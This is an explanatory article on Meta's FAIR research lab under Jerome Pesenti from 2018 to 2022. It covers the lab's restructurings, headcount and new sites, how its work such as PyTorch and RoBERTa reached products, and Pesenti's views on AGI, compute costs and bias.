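# Meta's FAIR lab under Jerome Pesenti and the restructurings of 2018 to 2022

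## Why did Facebook put Jerome Pesenti above its AI research lab in 2018?

FAIR is the long-term artificial intelligence research lab of Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021. The initials first stood for Facebook AI Research and now stand for Fundamental AI Research. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), set up the lab in 2013 and was its first director. In January 2018 Facebook hired Jerome Pesenti, a former IBM executive, for the new post of vice president of AI. He took charge of FAIR and Applied Machine Learning (AML), the group that put machine learning into the company's products. The arrangement lasted until June 2022, when Meta broke up Pesenti's organisation, moved FAIR into its virtual and augmented reality division and announced his departure.

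### FAIR and Applied Machine Learning before 2018

Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, told Fortune in 2020 that the company had long shied away from research with no direct tie to a product, and he called the decision to create FAIR "a big change". By 2013 Facebook was using simple forms of machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data, to choose what people saw in their News Feeds. Some of its engineers had started to experiment with convolutional neural networks, an image-recognition technique that LeCun had developed at Bell Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, saw promise in the work. He hired a researcher away from Google and then approached LeCun, according to *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, Popular Science's 2015 profile of the lab.

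LeCun was not looking for a job when Facebook called him and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), for advice on getting into the field. He told the NYU Center for Data Science soon after his appointment that when the company asked whether he would join, he said he would not leave NYU or New York and suggested other people. Zuckerberg talked to him by phone and again in California, and eventually accepted both conditions. LeCun announced the lab on his Facebook page on 9 December 2013, in a post reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013).

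LeCun told Popular Science that Zuckerberg gave him "carte blanche" and told him to build the best AI research lab in the world. LeCun believed this required long-term goals ambitious enough to attract good people, some freedom for those people to choose their work, and openness about the results. He set human-like intelligence as the goal. He later told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that he did not think Facebook's leaders expected quick results.

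Under its policy of openness, FAIR let its researchers set their own agenda and often work with academics elsewhere. They published nearly all their work and released much of their code for anyone to use. Facebook (2018) restated this policy six months after Pesenti arrived. Its best-known product is PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks that a handful of FAIR researchers started and the company announced in early 2017. LeCun favored openness partly because it helped with recruitment and partly because he thought the problem was too big for any single company to solve alone. Pesenti later added a commercial reason in *Facebook as an AI company*, an interview with Turck. He said that because Facebook did not sell AI to other businesses, it lost little by giving its models away and gained whatever improvements outsiders made to them.

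Facebook formed AML in September 2015 under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had come from Microsoft. *Inside Facebook's Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that by the following spring it had about 100 people, compared with FAIR's 50. Its main asset was FBLearner Flow, an internal platform on which engineers anywhere in the company could build and run machine-learning models. About 750 engineers in 40 product teams were using it by March 2016. The models helped pick the posts and advertisements each user saw, recognised faces in photographs and flagged likely spam messages. Facebook's own translation models handled two billion News Feed items a day and had replaced Microsoft's Bing.

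Candela oversimplified a little when he described AML as the commercialisation arm of FAIR. Much of AML's work did not originate in FAIR, and Schroepfer told Higginbotham in the same article that some of FAIR's research would never reach a product. But the two groups did exchange work. FAIR found a way to train a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in under an hour. AML then trained image-recognition networks on as many as 3.5 billion public pictures with hashtags, which would have been impractical at the old speeds. In an account of the lab's first five years, Facebook credited the record accuracy of those networks to the partnership.

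Few of Facebook's rivals divided the work like this. At Microsoft, a researcher might work directly with a product team to build a tool. Candela had worked there and thought that good ideas stayed with whichever team had them first, so he wanted one group that served every product. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that this would work, since most machine-learning models do not carry over from one application to the next. Under this design, FAIR and AML each reported to Schroepfer, and nobody below him was responsible for both.

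### The appointment of January 2018

LeCun, who took part in the search, told Quartz that Facebook chose Pesenti for his experience in research, management and product development. Pesenti had co-founded Vivisimo, a search-software company that IBM bought. He then helped lead IBM's work on Watson, a question-answering system that IBM was turning into a line of business software. According to Becker's Hospital Review, his posts at IBM included chief scientist for big data, vice president of the Watson Platform and vice president of Watson Core Technology. From IBM he went to BenevolentAI, a British startup that used machine learning to look for new drugs, where he ran the technology arm, BenevolentTech.

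The new lines of command, as Quartz described them, were simple:

| Person or team | Answered to before | Answered to afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Pesenti, vice president of AI | (new post) | Schroepfer |
| Yann LeCun, FAIR | Schroepfer | Pesenti |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, AML | Schroepfer | Pesenti |
| AML's infrastructure engineers | Candela | Facebook's infrastructure division |

Pesenti took over day-to-day management of both groups and the coordination of AI strategy across the company, while LeCun kept control of FAIR's research direction. Schroepfer said in a statement, quoted in City A.M.'s *Facebook hires Jerome Pesenti, an expert from UK startup BenevolentAI*, that LeCun would also look after the lab's culture. Accounts conflict on who would be the AI "evangelist", the company's public advocate for the field. Quartz listed the role among the tasks that LeCun was happy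 to hand over, but LeCun's own post of the same week listed external evangelism among the things he would go on doing.

LeCun told Quartz that the post was needed because both groups had been reporting to a chief technology officer, Schroepfer, "who no longer has the bandwidth to take care of that". AI had become more important to Facebook and more of its systems depended on deep learning, so somebody had to oversee the work from research through development and keep it connected to the products. This was LeCun's account of Schroepfer's workload. Schroepfer himself cited growing investment in AI for user safety, content selection, and new virtual and augmented reality products, which is consistent with LeCun's explanation.

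Facebook probably also wanted research to move into products faster. A spokesperson told CNBC that the changes should help technology pass between FAIR and AML, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That goal would help explain why Facebook put one executive over both groups. Schroepfer's lack of time doesn't fully explain it, because he could have eased his load with a separate deputy for each.

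The transfer of AML's infrastructure staff is further evidence of this. While Facebook's use of AI was growing at its fastest, much of AML had worked with the infrastructure division to ensure the company's servers could tag, translate and rank quickly enough. The load was heavy, with a sizable fraction of all the data Facebook stored passing through machine-learning systems, according to *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (2018), a technical paper the company published a month after the reorganisation. Under the new plan, the engineers who did this work moved to the infrastructure division. Those who stayed in AML were to work more closely with FAIR on long-term projects and bring the results into Facebook, Instagram and the Oculus virtual-reality business. AML thus gave up much of its engineering work and became more of an applied research group, which made it more natural to place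 alongside FAIR.

Some reporters linked the appointment to outside pressure on Facebook. The Washington Post, in an article that the South China Morning Post carried as *Facebook competes with Google and Microsoft, hiring AI experts and reshuffling its management*, placed the reshuffle in the context of criticism over fake news and addiction to the site. The timing lends this some support, since Facebook had just announced major changes to how it ranked posts in the News Feed, and so does Schroepfer's mention of keeping users safe. But neither he nor LeCun presented the appointment as a response to critics, so the link remains the journalists' inference.

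### Did Pesenti replace LeCun?

Quartz opened its report by saying that Facebook had "replaced the man Mark Zuckerberg recruited". SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook as new AI boss joins* called Pesenti LeCun's "replacement", and Business Insider's *Facebook gets a new AI boss as it reorganizes* used the same verb as Quartz. Both later articles relied on the Quartz story and took the same LeCun quotation from it, so the three reports are not independent.

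Within days, LeCun wrote a Facebook post, which City A.M. quoted at length, complaining of a "number of misinterpretations". He wrote of Pesenti, "He is not replacing me as director of FAIR." LeCun explained that the vice president position was new and that FAIR remained a separate entity with its own management. That management had already changed "several months ago", when LeCun became chief AI scientist.

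He was right that the post was new. Quartz called it newly created in the same article, and Aiello's *Facebook hires the scientist who helped build IBM Watson* reports that a Facebook spokesman told CNBC the same. FAIR also kept its name and remained separate within what the company was calling the Facebook AI organisation by the end of 2018.

The date of the change is less certain. CNBC described LeCun as leaving the director's post in January. Schroepfer implied much the same when he presented Pesenti's arrival as letting LeCun "now" give his full attention to research. LeCun also spoke to Quartz about handing over the management of more than a hundred researchers, which would be odd if he had given it up the previous autumn.

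One document seems to favour his version. LeCun's *Expanding Facebook AI Research to Montreal*, a company announcement, is dated September 2017, four months before the press heard of the title "Chief AI Scientist", and its byline gives him that title. But this is weak evidence, because an editor can update an author's title on a web page at any time after publication. Without a copy of the page saved in 2017, the byline cannot settle the matter.

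Later records disagree about when LeCun stopped being director. LittleSis' *Yann LeCunn has/had a position (Director AI Research) at Meta*, an entry in a database of influential people whose wording looks copied from LeCun's LinkedIn profile, has him as director from December 2013 to February 2018. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*, a short biography, ends his directorship in 2017 and starts his new role in 2018. When LeCun confirmed in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, he counted five years as founding director and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. Those figures would put the handover at the end of 2018, which nobody has suggested, so he was evidently rounding. Most likely, LeCun began to give up managerial duties during 2017 and the change became complete, and public, when Pesenti arrived.

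It is also unclear who ran FAIR from day to day in those months. The passages City A.M. quoted from LeCun's post mention a management structure but don't name a manager. Quartz and CNBC don't name a new director either. The Facebook spokesman told CNBC that "several leaders" of FAIR would report to Pesenti, which suggests a group rather than a single successor. FAIR had at least the outline of such a group. Rob Fergus and Léon Bottou were leading the vision and language teams by 2015, and Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University, had been hired to head the Montreal lab in 2017. The reports of January 2018 don't describe any of them as director of the whole lab.

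Both sides were partly right. Pesenti took over from LeCun as the executive who answered for FAIR to Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, and LeCun now reported to Pesenti. But Pesenti did not become FAIR's director. For a reader outside the company, "replaced" was a blunt but fair description of the change.

LeCun stepped aside willingly. He had helped to find Pesenti, and he told Quartz that he was "quite happy" to give up the parts of the job that he was losing. "I kind of hated being a director," he said in an interview that MIT Technology Review published in January 2026 (English wording as quoted in Briefly's *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager*). He said he could manage people but did not like doing it, and he thought of himself as more of a visionary and a scientist.

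He said this just after leaving Meta, while explaining why he would not be chief executive of his own startup, so his account may have become more emphatic with time. It also fits poorly with what he told NYU on taking the job, when he cited his "quite a bit of experience" in managing industrial research as a qualification. But it agrees with what he said in the week of the reorganisation, when he had less reason to play down an interest in management.

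## How did FAIR grow, and who ran it, between 2018 and 2022?

FAIR had between 100 and 130 people when Pesenti arrived in January 2018, and it may have had about 300 by the spring of 2020. It grew from six sites to eight during 2018. Pesenti was responsible for the lab throughout, and LeCun guided its science. From about 2020, researchers Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes shared the title of managing director.

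### How many people worked there?

Facebook did not publish headcounts for FAIR. When Turck asked Pesenti in the spring of 2020 whether the lab still had 300 researchers in eight offices, he replied, "We don't share, but ballpark is good." The earlier figures come from news reports of January 2018, a press briefing by LeCun covered in *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs* (Vanian, 2018), and an outsider's count in VentureBeat (2019).

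| Date | Size of FAIR | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | roughly 100 | Quartz |
| January 2018 | more than 130 | CNBC |
| July 2018 | about 170 | LeCun, in Vanian |
| July 2019 | 146 | Mutale Nkonde, in VentureBeat |
| Spring 2020 | about 300 | Pesenti's interviewer, in Turck |

The two January figures appeared in the same week, so growth cannot explain the gap between them. The reporters were probably counting different people. FAIR employed research scientists, research engineers and doctoral students, and many of its scientists were professors who worked there part-time. At the Paris lab, for example, Quartz reported that Facebook planned to have 60 researchers, or about 100 people including students.

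Nkonde was a fellow at the research institute Data & Society and a co-author of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress. Her count is lower than the one LeCun gave a year earlier, but FAIR probably did not shrink, because it was recruiting hard in between. VentureBeat did not explain her method, but as an outsider she presumably relied on public profiles and staff lists, which would miss some people.

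She also found that none of the 146 was of African descent. Facebook had released company-wide diversity statistics that same week without separate figures for its AI divisions, so outsiders could not check her result. It is hard to reconcile with Quartz's remark in 2018 that the Paris lab attracted talent from Africa. She may have missed those people or classified them differently, or they may have left. But even an incomplete count of 146 people probably covered most of the lab, so the finding is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. At a VentureBeat conference that month, Pesenti said of the company's progress, "It's still very far from where we ought to be."

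The figure of 300 is the least reliable in the table. Turck thought he had read it somewhere, and Pesenti agreed only that it was about right. If it was, FAIR had grown by roughly three quarters in under two years. There is no reliable public count for 2021 or 2022. In Meta's anniversary post, *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), Pineau mentioned only "hundreds" of people who had joined over the decade.

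Whatever its exact size, FAIR was a small part of Facebook's AI workforce. Pesenti told Turck that thousands of engineers and researchers spent most of their time on machine learning. Most of the machine-learning engineers worked outside his organisation, though it did most of the research.

### New labs and joint appointments

In July 2018 LeCun announced a new lab in Pittsburgh and senior hires for Seattle, London and Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park. By December Facebook listed eight labs, in those four places and in New York, Paris, Montreal and Tel Aviv. Quartz had counted six in January, so the two additions were probably Pittsburgh and London. Facebook had added a Boston site by June 2021, when one of the site's researchers spoke at a company event.

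LeCun chose the lab locations to suit the people he wanted to hire. "Basically you have to get the talent where it is," he said at the July briefing. Many professors would not move to California, so Facebook opened labs near their universities. Jessica Hodgins, who took charge in Pittsburgh, was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and had run Disney's research lab in the city. Jitendra Malik came from the University of California, Berkeley, to lead FAIR in Menlo Park. Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington joined in Seattle. The London lab gained Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford and the team from Bloomsbury AI, a startup that worked on software for understanding text.

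Recruitment influenced what the lab studied as well as where. The Pittsburgh office was to work on robotics, among other things, although Facebook sold no robots. LeCun said that robots were a hard test of whether machines could learn quickly, and that the company might apply the underlying ideas elsewhere. He also admitted that many of the best AI researchers worked with robots, and that a lab without a robotics programme would have little to offer them.

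Most of the new hires kept their university posts under an arrangement LeCun called dual affiliation. They divided the week between Facebook and their university, and continued to teach, advise students and publish. LeCun and Rob Fergus held posts at NYU, Pineau at McGill, and Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra at Georgia Tech. The professors gained computing power and engineering help that few universities could provide. Facebook also gave millions of dollars to the departments it hired from, to spare professors some fundraising. LeCun compared the arrangement to that of medical and law professors who also practise.

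It answered a common complaint that technology companies were emptying universities of the people who train the next generation. Three years earlier Uber had hired about 40 researchers from a Carnegie Mellon robotics centre, which LeCun said people had seen as "kind of a takeover". He told the briefing that Facebook consulted university administrators before hiring because it would need their students later. "That would be stupid if by establishing ourselves there, we kill the pipeline," he said. This reason for restraint is believable because it rests on the company's own interest. Still, a professor who spends half the week at Facebook has less time for a university, and LeCun gave no figures on how much teaching or supervision the departments lost.

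### The expansion in Paris

Paris was FAIR's first lab outside the United States. LeCun said in TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020) that Facebook had first planned to open in London. Google's AI company, DeepMind, was already recruiting there, whereas continental Europe was "completely open". LeCun also told Quartz that some visas were easier to get in France than in the United States, which had become slightly less attractive to some researchers. The 30 people then in the Paris lab came from 12 countries.

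The day before the news of Pesenti's appointment, Facebook said it would double the number of its Paris researchers to 60. It would also raise the number of doctoral places it funded in France from 10 to 40 (Meyer 2018, *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive*). The company set aside €10 million over five years for these places and for servers and data that French public institutions could use. LeCun's post of July 2018 gives the increase in doctoral places as 15 to 40, perhaps because five more students had started by then.

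The doctoral places used a French scheme called CIFRE, which dates from 1981. A company takes on a student for the three years of a thesis and supervises the work jointly with a researcher at a partner university. The student gets access to industrial computing and data while earning an ordinary doctorate, and the company gets the research and a chance to assess a possible employee.

*Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a study by the French consultancy Asterès, traced 123 people who had worked at FAIR Paris since 2015. Of these, 64 had joined as doctoral students and 59 as researchers or engineers. At three years per thesis, 64 students over ten years is an average of fewer than 20 at a time. The lab may have had 40 at its peak, but it cannot have kept that many for long unless Asterès missed many people, which is possible because it relied mainly on LinkedIn profiles.

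Of the 42 students who had finished, 16 were still at Meta and 26 had gone elsewhere, which suggests that Facebook was training more researchers than it kept. Asterès presented these departures as a benefit to France, because nearly all the former members it traced had stayed in the country and several had helped found AI companies there. Meta paid for the study, and Asterès did not ask what those people would have done without FAIR.

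### Who ran the lab?

Pesenti was responsible for much more than FAIR. He told Turck that his team improved products, built software systems such as PyTorch, and did research. FAIR did the fundamental research, and another team did applied research. Facebook described its AI organisation similarly at ACL (2020), a computational linguistics conference it sponsored, where it said the applied team worked to improve products used "at huge scale".

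LeCun remained in charge of scientific direction, and Pesenti described him in 2020 as "still very involved". The sites had their own leaders, including Hodgins in Pittsburgh, Malik in Menlo Park, Pineau in Montreal and Bordes in Paris. Bordes was already director of the Paris lab in January 2018, according to Business Insider's *Facebook is planning to spend €10 million expanding its artificial intelligence centre*.

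Pineau and Bordes later became co-managing directors of the whole of FAIR. Facebook does not seem to have announced the change, but Bordes's career suggests it happened around early 2020. AI-Pulse's *Antoine Bordes* (2025), a conference biography, credits him with nine years at the lab, the last three as co-managing director. He had joined in 2014 and, according to The Org's *Antoine Bordes*, an entry in an online company directory, started at the defence company Helsing in March 2023. In July 2019, Calcalist's *Companies Must Invest in Research Unrelated to Their Product, Says Facebook Exec* (2019) still called him director of artificial intelligence research. The estimate could be off by several months because the biography counts in whole years.

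Pineau's time as co-managing director is harder to date. Elevate's *Joelle Pineau*, an undated speaker's biography, gives her that title at Facebook AI Research. It uses the name Facebook, so it probably predates the company's change of name to Meta in October 2021. Meta's *Joelle Pineau*, a staff profile, lists the same title beside a later one, vice president of AI research. When Meta announced the end of Pesenti's organisation in June 2022, it named Pineau, Bordes and LeCun as FAIR's leaders.

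None of these records shows that the two took up the post on the same day, or how they divided the work. A split by geography would have been natural, since one was in Montreal and the other had run the Paris lab, but no public document confirms it. It is also unclear who managed the lab from day to day from early 2018 until about 2020.

Even less is known about FAIR Accel. The programme for an online event in June 2021, at which Facebook marked six years of FAIR in Paris, lists Bordes as "Co-Director of FAIR Accel" and the lab's other speakers as members of FAIR Paris or FAIR New York. Bordes's title implies a second director, but the programme does not name one. "Accel" may be short for "accelerate", which would suit a unit that sped up selected projects, but this is a guess. Bordes's talk was about the past year at FAIR as a whole, so its subject does not clarify the unit's role. No public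 account seems to explain what FAIR Accel did, how large it was or how it differed from the rest of the lab.

### From the lab to the products

FAIR was less separate from applied research in practice than it was on paper. At the same 2021 event, a FAIR scientist from Menlo Park and a Facebook product director gave a joint talk on recognising goods in photographs, which the company wanted to do for its shopping services. Pineau wrote in 2023 of a "constant flow of ideas" between the lab and the product teams. PyTorch and the language model RoBERTa are two of the clearer examples of this exchange.

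Facebook had two main toolkits for neural networks before 2018. Researchers liked PyTorch because they could change an experiment quickly. Caffe2 was better suited to running finished models for users, and it ran on more than a billion phones. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had created ONNX, a common format that let engineers move a model from one toolkit to another. But engineers still had to move a model out of PyTorch before they could use it in a product.

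PyTorch 1.0 brought Caffe2's production features and ONNX into PyTorch. Engineers could write a model in "eager" mode, which carries out each operation immediately, so mistakes are easy to find. They could then switch to "graph" mode, which works out the whole calculation in advance and can run it more efficiently. Facebook announced the new version in May 2018, released a preview in October and finished the rollout in December. The FAIR team's translation software ran 80 per cent faster on PyTorch than its previous version had. By 2020 Facebook was writing most of its own machine-learning applications in PyTorch, according to Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*.

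Pesenti's reorganisation deserves little credit for the merger, which was announced only about three months after his appointment, and ONNX already existed. The merger did fit the purpose of his organisation, and he kept PyTorch as one of its main projects.

RoBERTa reached products through content moderation. Such a model first learns to predict hidden words in a large amount of ordinary text, which nobody has to label by hand. Engineers then train it on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as posts that moderators have judged to be hate speech or bullying. It needs fewer of these examples because of the earlier training. Pesenti told Kahn that RoBERTa allowed Facebook to moderate such posts automatically.

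Kahn added that RoBERTa made automatic moderation possible in languages with little digital text, such as Burmese. He was probably thinking of XLM-R, a related model, since RoBERTa itself was trained on English. Pesenti explained to Turck that XLM-R was trained on a hundred languages at once, so that training in one could help with another. But TNW noted in August 2020 that critics faulted Facebook's hate-speech detection for not covering every language, and the company still employed 30,000 human moderators.

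Schroepfer told Kahn that he judged FAIR by its effect on Facebook's products, as he would a product team, but gave it more time. By that standard he thought the lab was "fairly easy to justify". Pesenti named four technologies that had made a large commercial difference: PyTorch, RoBERTa, automatic translation and a system for recognising objects in images. Both men had reason to defend the lab, and neither said how much of its work had never reached a product. Pineau later wrote that for every breakthrough, hundreds of ideas had not worked out.

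Most of Pesenti's examples predated his arrival, which shows how long Schroepfer was willing to wait for research to be used. FAIR had announced PyTorch in 2017 and published its new translation method that same year, after three years of work on it. Its best-known object-recognition research also dates from 2017. Only RoBERTa, which appeared in 2019, was new since Pesenti's arrival, and it was put to use unusually quickly. Facebook was under heavy pressure over hate speech and disinformation, and with more than two billion users it could not rely on human moderators alone. Schroepfer said this had created urgency and "a much clearer path to impact for certain kinds of technologies".

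FAIR also worked on robotics, which Bordes told Calcalist in 2019 had no connection to Facebook's business at the time. He defended the work by arguing that a company that funds only research related to its products will miss new opportunities, and that Facebook would be ready if it ever took an interest in robots.

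## What did Pesenti believe about AGI, computing power and AI's harms?

Pesenti thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a misleading term and that AI experiments could not keep growing tenfold a year. He also thought that biased and unreliable systems deserved more attention than the prospect of machines taking over. Growth did slow, as he expected. But he said in December 2019 that nobody could afford an experiment costing at least $100 million, and by 2025 a company had paid for one.

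### Why he rejected the term AGI

AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. OpenAI and DeepMind had made it their stated goal, and in December 2019 Knight, a senior writer at Wired, asked Pesenti whether Facebook was pursuing it too. Pesenti said FAIR's objective was "to match human intelligence" and called it a great objective, but added that many people in the lab, including LeCun, thought the concept of AGI "doesn't really mean much".

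His main reason was that human intelligence is not general. He later told Turck that it is specific to our world and adapted to human survival. He also disliked that some people used the term to suggest the singularity, in which a machine as intelligent as a person keeps making itself more intelligent. Pesenti told Knight there was "no real model for that", because humans cannot make themselves more intelligent.

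In January 2020 Pesenti told Kahn, "I don't believe in AGI." He went on to call AGI "a bad term", but he wasn't denying that machines could ever match people, and only a month earlier he had endorsed human-level intelligence as a goal. He preferred to talk about narrower aims, such as software that can carry skills from one task to another or learn from less data. LeCun had founded FAIR to create human-like intelligence, and Pesenti kept that aim, so the lab was working towards AGI as the term is usually defined.

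His point about human intelligence is a good objection to the idea that AGI would solve every possible problem, but a weak one to the usual definition, which only compares a machine with people. The argument about self-improvement is weaker still. Engineers can rewrite an AI system in a way that people cannot rewrite their own brains, and a system that writes good code could help them. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". At least one leading developer now plans for runaway improvement, though Kaplan's warning doesn't prove that it will happen.

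Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and a co-founder of OpenAI, had warned for years that AI could endanger humanity. In May 2020, Pesenti wrote on Twitter that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about when he talks about AI" and that there was no such thing as AGI. Musk replied, "Facebook sucks."

Neither tweet contained much of an argument, but Pesenti made a better case in the interview Turck published in June. He said that nobody had a good idea of when machines would match human intelligence, but that it would not happen in the next decade. He objected that talk of a distant takeover made people forget the faults of systems already in use.

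He still held this view after leaving Meta. In *Jerome Pesenti*, a December 2022 episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent, he called AGI "a bullshit term" and, borrowing a company saying, said the field was 1 per cent of the way to human intelligence. He also said that recent progress had blown him away and that he would not have predicted it a year earlier. Since he had not foreseen that progress, he had little basis for a figure like 1 per cent.

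### The warning about computing costs

In July 2019 Pesenti told a VentureBeat conference that the growing demand for compute, the amount of calculation needed to build an AI system, was "keeping me up at night". He cited OpenAI's finding that compute for the most advanced systems had risen tenfold a year since 2012. Companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on one experiment. He expected growth to continue, but more slowly, and wanted engineers to get more out of their hardware and software. VentureBeat gave the example of Pluribus, a poker program from FAIR and Carnegie Mellon trained with only $150 of cloud computing.

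In the Wired interview that December, Pesenti told Knight that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold each year. An experiment might then cost seven figures, he said, but it would not reach nine or ten because "nobody can afford that". He concluded that "at some point we're going to hit the wall" and that in many ways the field already had. Wired's headline, reproduced in Eponymous Pickle's *AI to Hit the Wall?* (2019), said the field would "soon" hit it, a word Pesenti did not use, though his numbers implied it.

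If the largest experiment cost $1 million at the end of 2019 and the cost grew tenfold each year, it would reach $100 million after two years, $1 billion after three and $10 trillion by the end of 2026. Some limit had to exist, and Pesenti told Turck that he had been "just stating the obvious". But his forecast was more specific than that, because he named a price that nobody would pay.

### Did growth slow down?

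The best later figures come from *Trends in AI*, a set of measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, and from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). "Frontier" models are the most advanced of their time.

| What grew | Growth each year | Period | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the most advanced systems | 10 times | from 2012 | OpenAI, as cited by Pesenti |
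| Compute for frontier language models | 5 times | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Compute for AI models generally | 4.4 times | since 2010 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training frontier models | 2 to 3 times | eight years to 2024 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5 times | current estimate, 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Computing performance per dollar of AI chips | about 1.5 times | since 2023 | Epoch AI |

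Pesenti was right that tenfold growth would not last. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown about fivefold a year, and it puts the top of its range at sixfold. Over six years, fivefold growth multiplies compute by about 16,000, whereas tenfold growth would have multiplied it by a million.

Part of the gap may arise because OpenAI looked at the systems that used the most computing power over a short period, while Epoch AI's series, which starts in 2010, covers a much wider set of models. Computing power use across the whole field may never have grown tenfold a year.

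Cost rises more slowly than compute because each new generation of chips does more work for the same money, but Pesenti also treated the two as rising at the same rate. If compute rose tenfold in a year and chips improved at the recent rate, the cost would rise about sevenfold. That is still unsustainable, but it would have taken longer to hit the wall.

### Could anybody afford it?

The clearest counterexample to his price limit is Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million to train, so the industry reached nine figures within about five and a half years of the interview. If the largest experiments of 2019 cost between $1 million and $10 million, costs grew by a factor of two to three each year, in line with what Cottier and colleagues found.

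The estimate comes from outside xAI and could be far off. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. But the Grok 4 figure would have to be almost five times too high for the true cost to fall below $100 million.

No training run on record has cost $1 billion or more. The most expensive in Epoch AI's estimates, which Dror Poleg charts to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier*, is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest models to cost more than $1 billion to train by 2027. These estimates spread the price of the chips over their working life and count only each model's share, so a company that has to buy the chips first needs much more cash.

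Even so, the leading companies could probably pay for a billion-dollar training run. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't directly show what one model costs, but a billion-dollar run would take only about a tenth of that quarter's spending.

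Pesenti's mistake was probably to judge the limit by what Facebook and Google would spend on research in 2019. He did not foresee how much money investors and customers would put into companies whose main product was an AI model. Epoch AI credits rapid growth in revenue and funding for Anthropic's and OpenAI's ability to buy more compute. It also says that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building computing capacity much faster than that would require dramatic economic changes. Growth in compute may still reach a limit, but at a far higher cost than Pesenti named.

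### Was he right about efficiency?

His advice to get more out of each unit of compute has held up better than his price limit. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Some of them set new performance records. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from the previous year, took about five times that many. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, the methods by which models learn.

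"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more compute. The figures therefore show that a developer can make strong models with moderate compute, but they don't rule out that the very best models need more.

Kaplan's data also show that a model can improve without getting better at predicting text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability rose from 130 to 133 to 140 because the company had improved the later stage, in which a model learns by trial and reward. That stage also uses compute, so the gain did not come entirely from using compute more efficiently.

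Pesenti expected efficiency to matter because budgets would run out. Companies did become more efficient, but they also spent more. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### What Meta built in his last months

Pesenti never argued against large models. Even while explaining the wall to Turck, he said he was pushing his team to find the next advance that greater scale could bring. By 2022 Meta was spending heavily on scale.

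In January of that year Meta announced the Research SuperCluster, a computer for training AI models. It had 6,080 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and Meta planned to expand it to 16,000. Nvidia had launched its eight-chip A100 machines at $199,000 each. At that price the first stage would have cost about $150 million and the full system about $400 million, not counting buildings and power, though Meta may have paid a different price. On Gradient Dissent, Pesenti called the computer "staggeringly expensive" but would not give the cost.

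The machine cost nine figures, but it was not for a single experiment. Many research teams would share it for years, so the purchase did not strictly contradict what Pesenti told Wired. The models Meta was training at the time cost far less.

OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in May 2022, cost about $3 million to train by a rough estimate, which is in the seven-figure range that Pesenti had described in 2019. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta trained it on 992 A100 chips over about two months. The estimate assumes a rental price of $2 per chip per hour and leaves out salaries and failed trials.

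Two years earlier his team had released BlenderBot, a chatbot with 9 billion parameters, which he told Turck was the largest chat model available. OPT-175B was about 19 times larger, so Meta's published language models had grown a little over fourfold a year. That is well below the tenfold rate, though two models are too few to establish a trend and parameter count is only a rough guide to cost.

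Meta offered the full OPT-175B model to researchers on request, in keeping with Pesenti's belief in open research. He worried that few institutions could afford to train such models. "I'm not seeing how we can avoid this, given how well it works," he said on the podcast. He still thought the field was wasteful, but took some comfort in Stable Diffusion, a free image generator he could run on his own computer.

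### Bias and the Responsible AI team

Pesenti wanted discussion of AI's harms to focus on existing systems. He told Turck that AI should work equally well for people of every skin colour and origin, behave reliably, and be open to inspection and control. He said that moderation software had to treat users fairly and that a self-driving car must not suddenly leave the road.

Pesenti told the VentureBeat conference that bias usually came from the data rather than from the people who built a system. Lade Obamehinti, who worked on Facebook's virtual and augmented reality business, had recently found that the camera software in Portal, the company's video-calling device, did not work on people with darker skin, like her. She then created a programme called Inclusive AI, which Facebook used to check products for bias. The case only partly fits Pesenti's explanation. Data may have caused the fault,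 but it was noticed by an employee whom it affected, which is a reason to care who builds a system.

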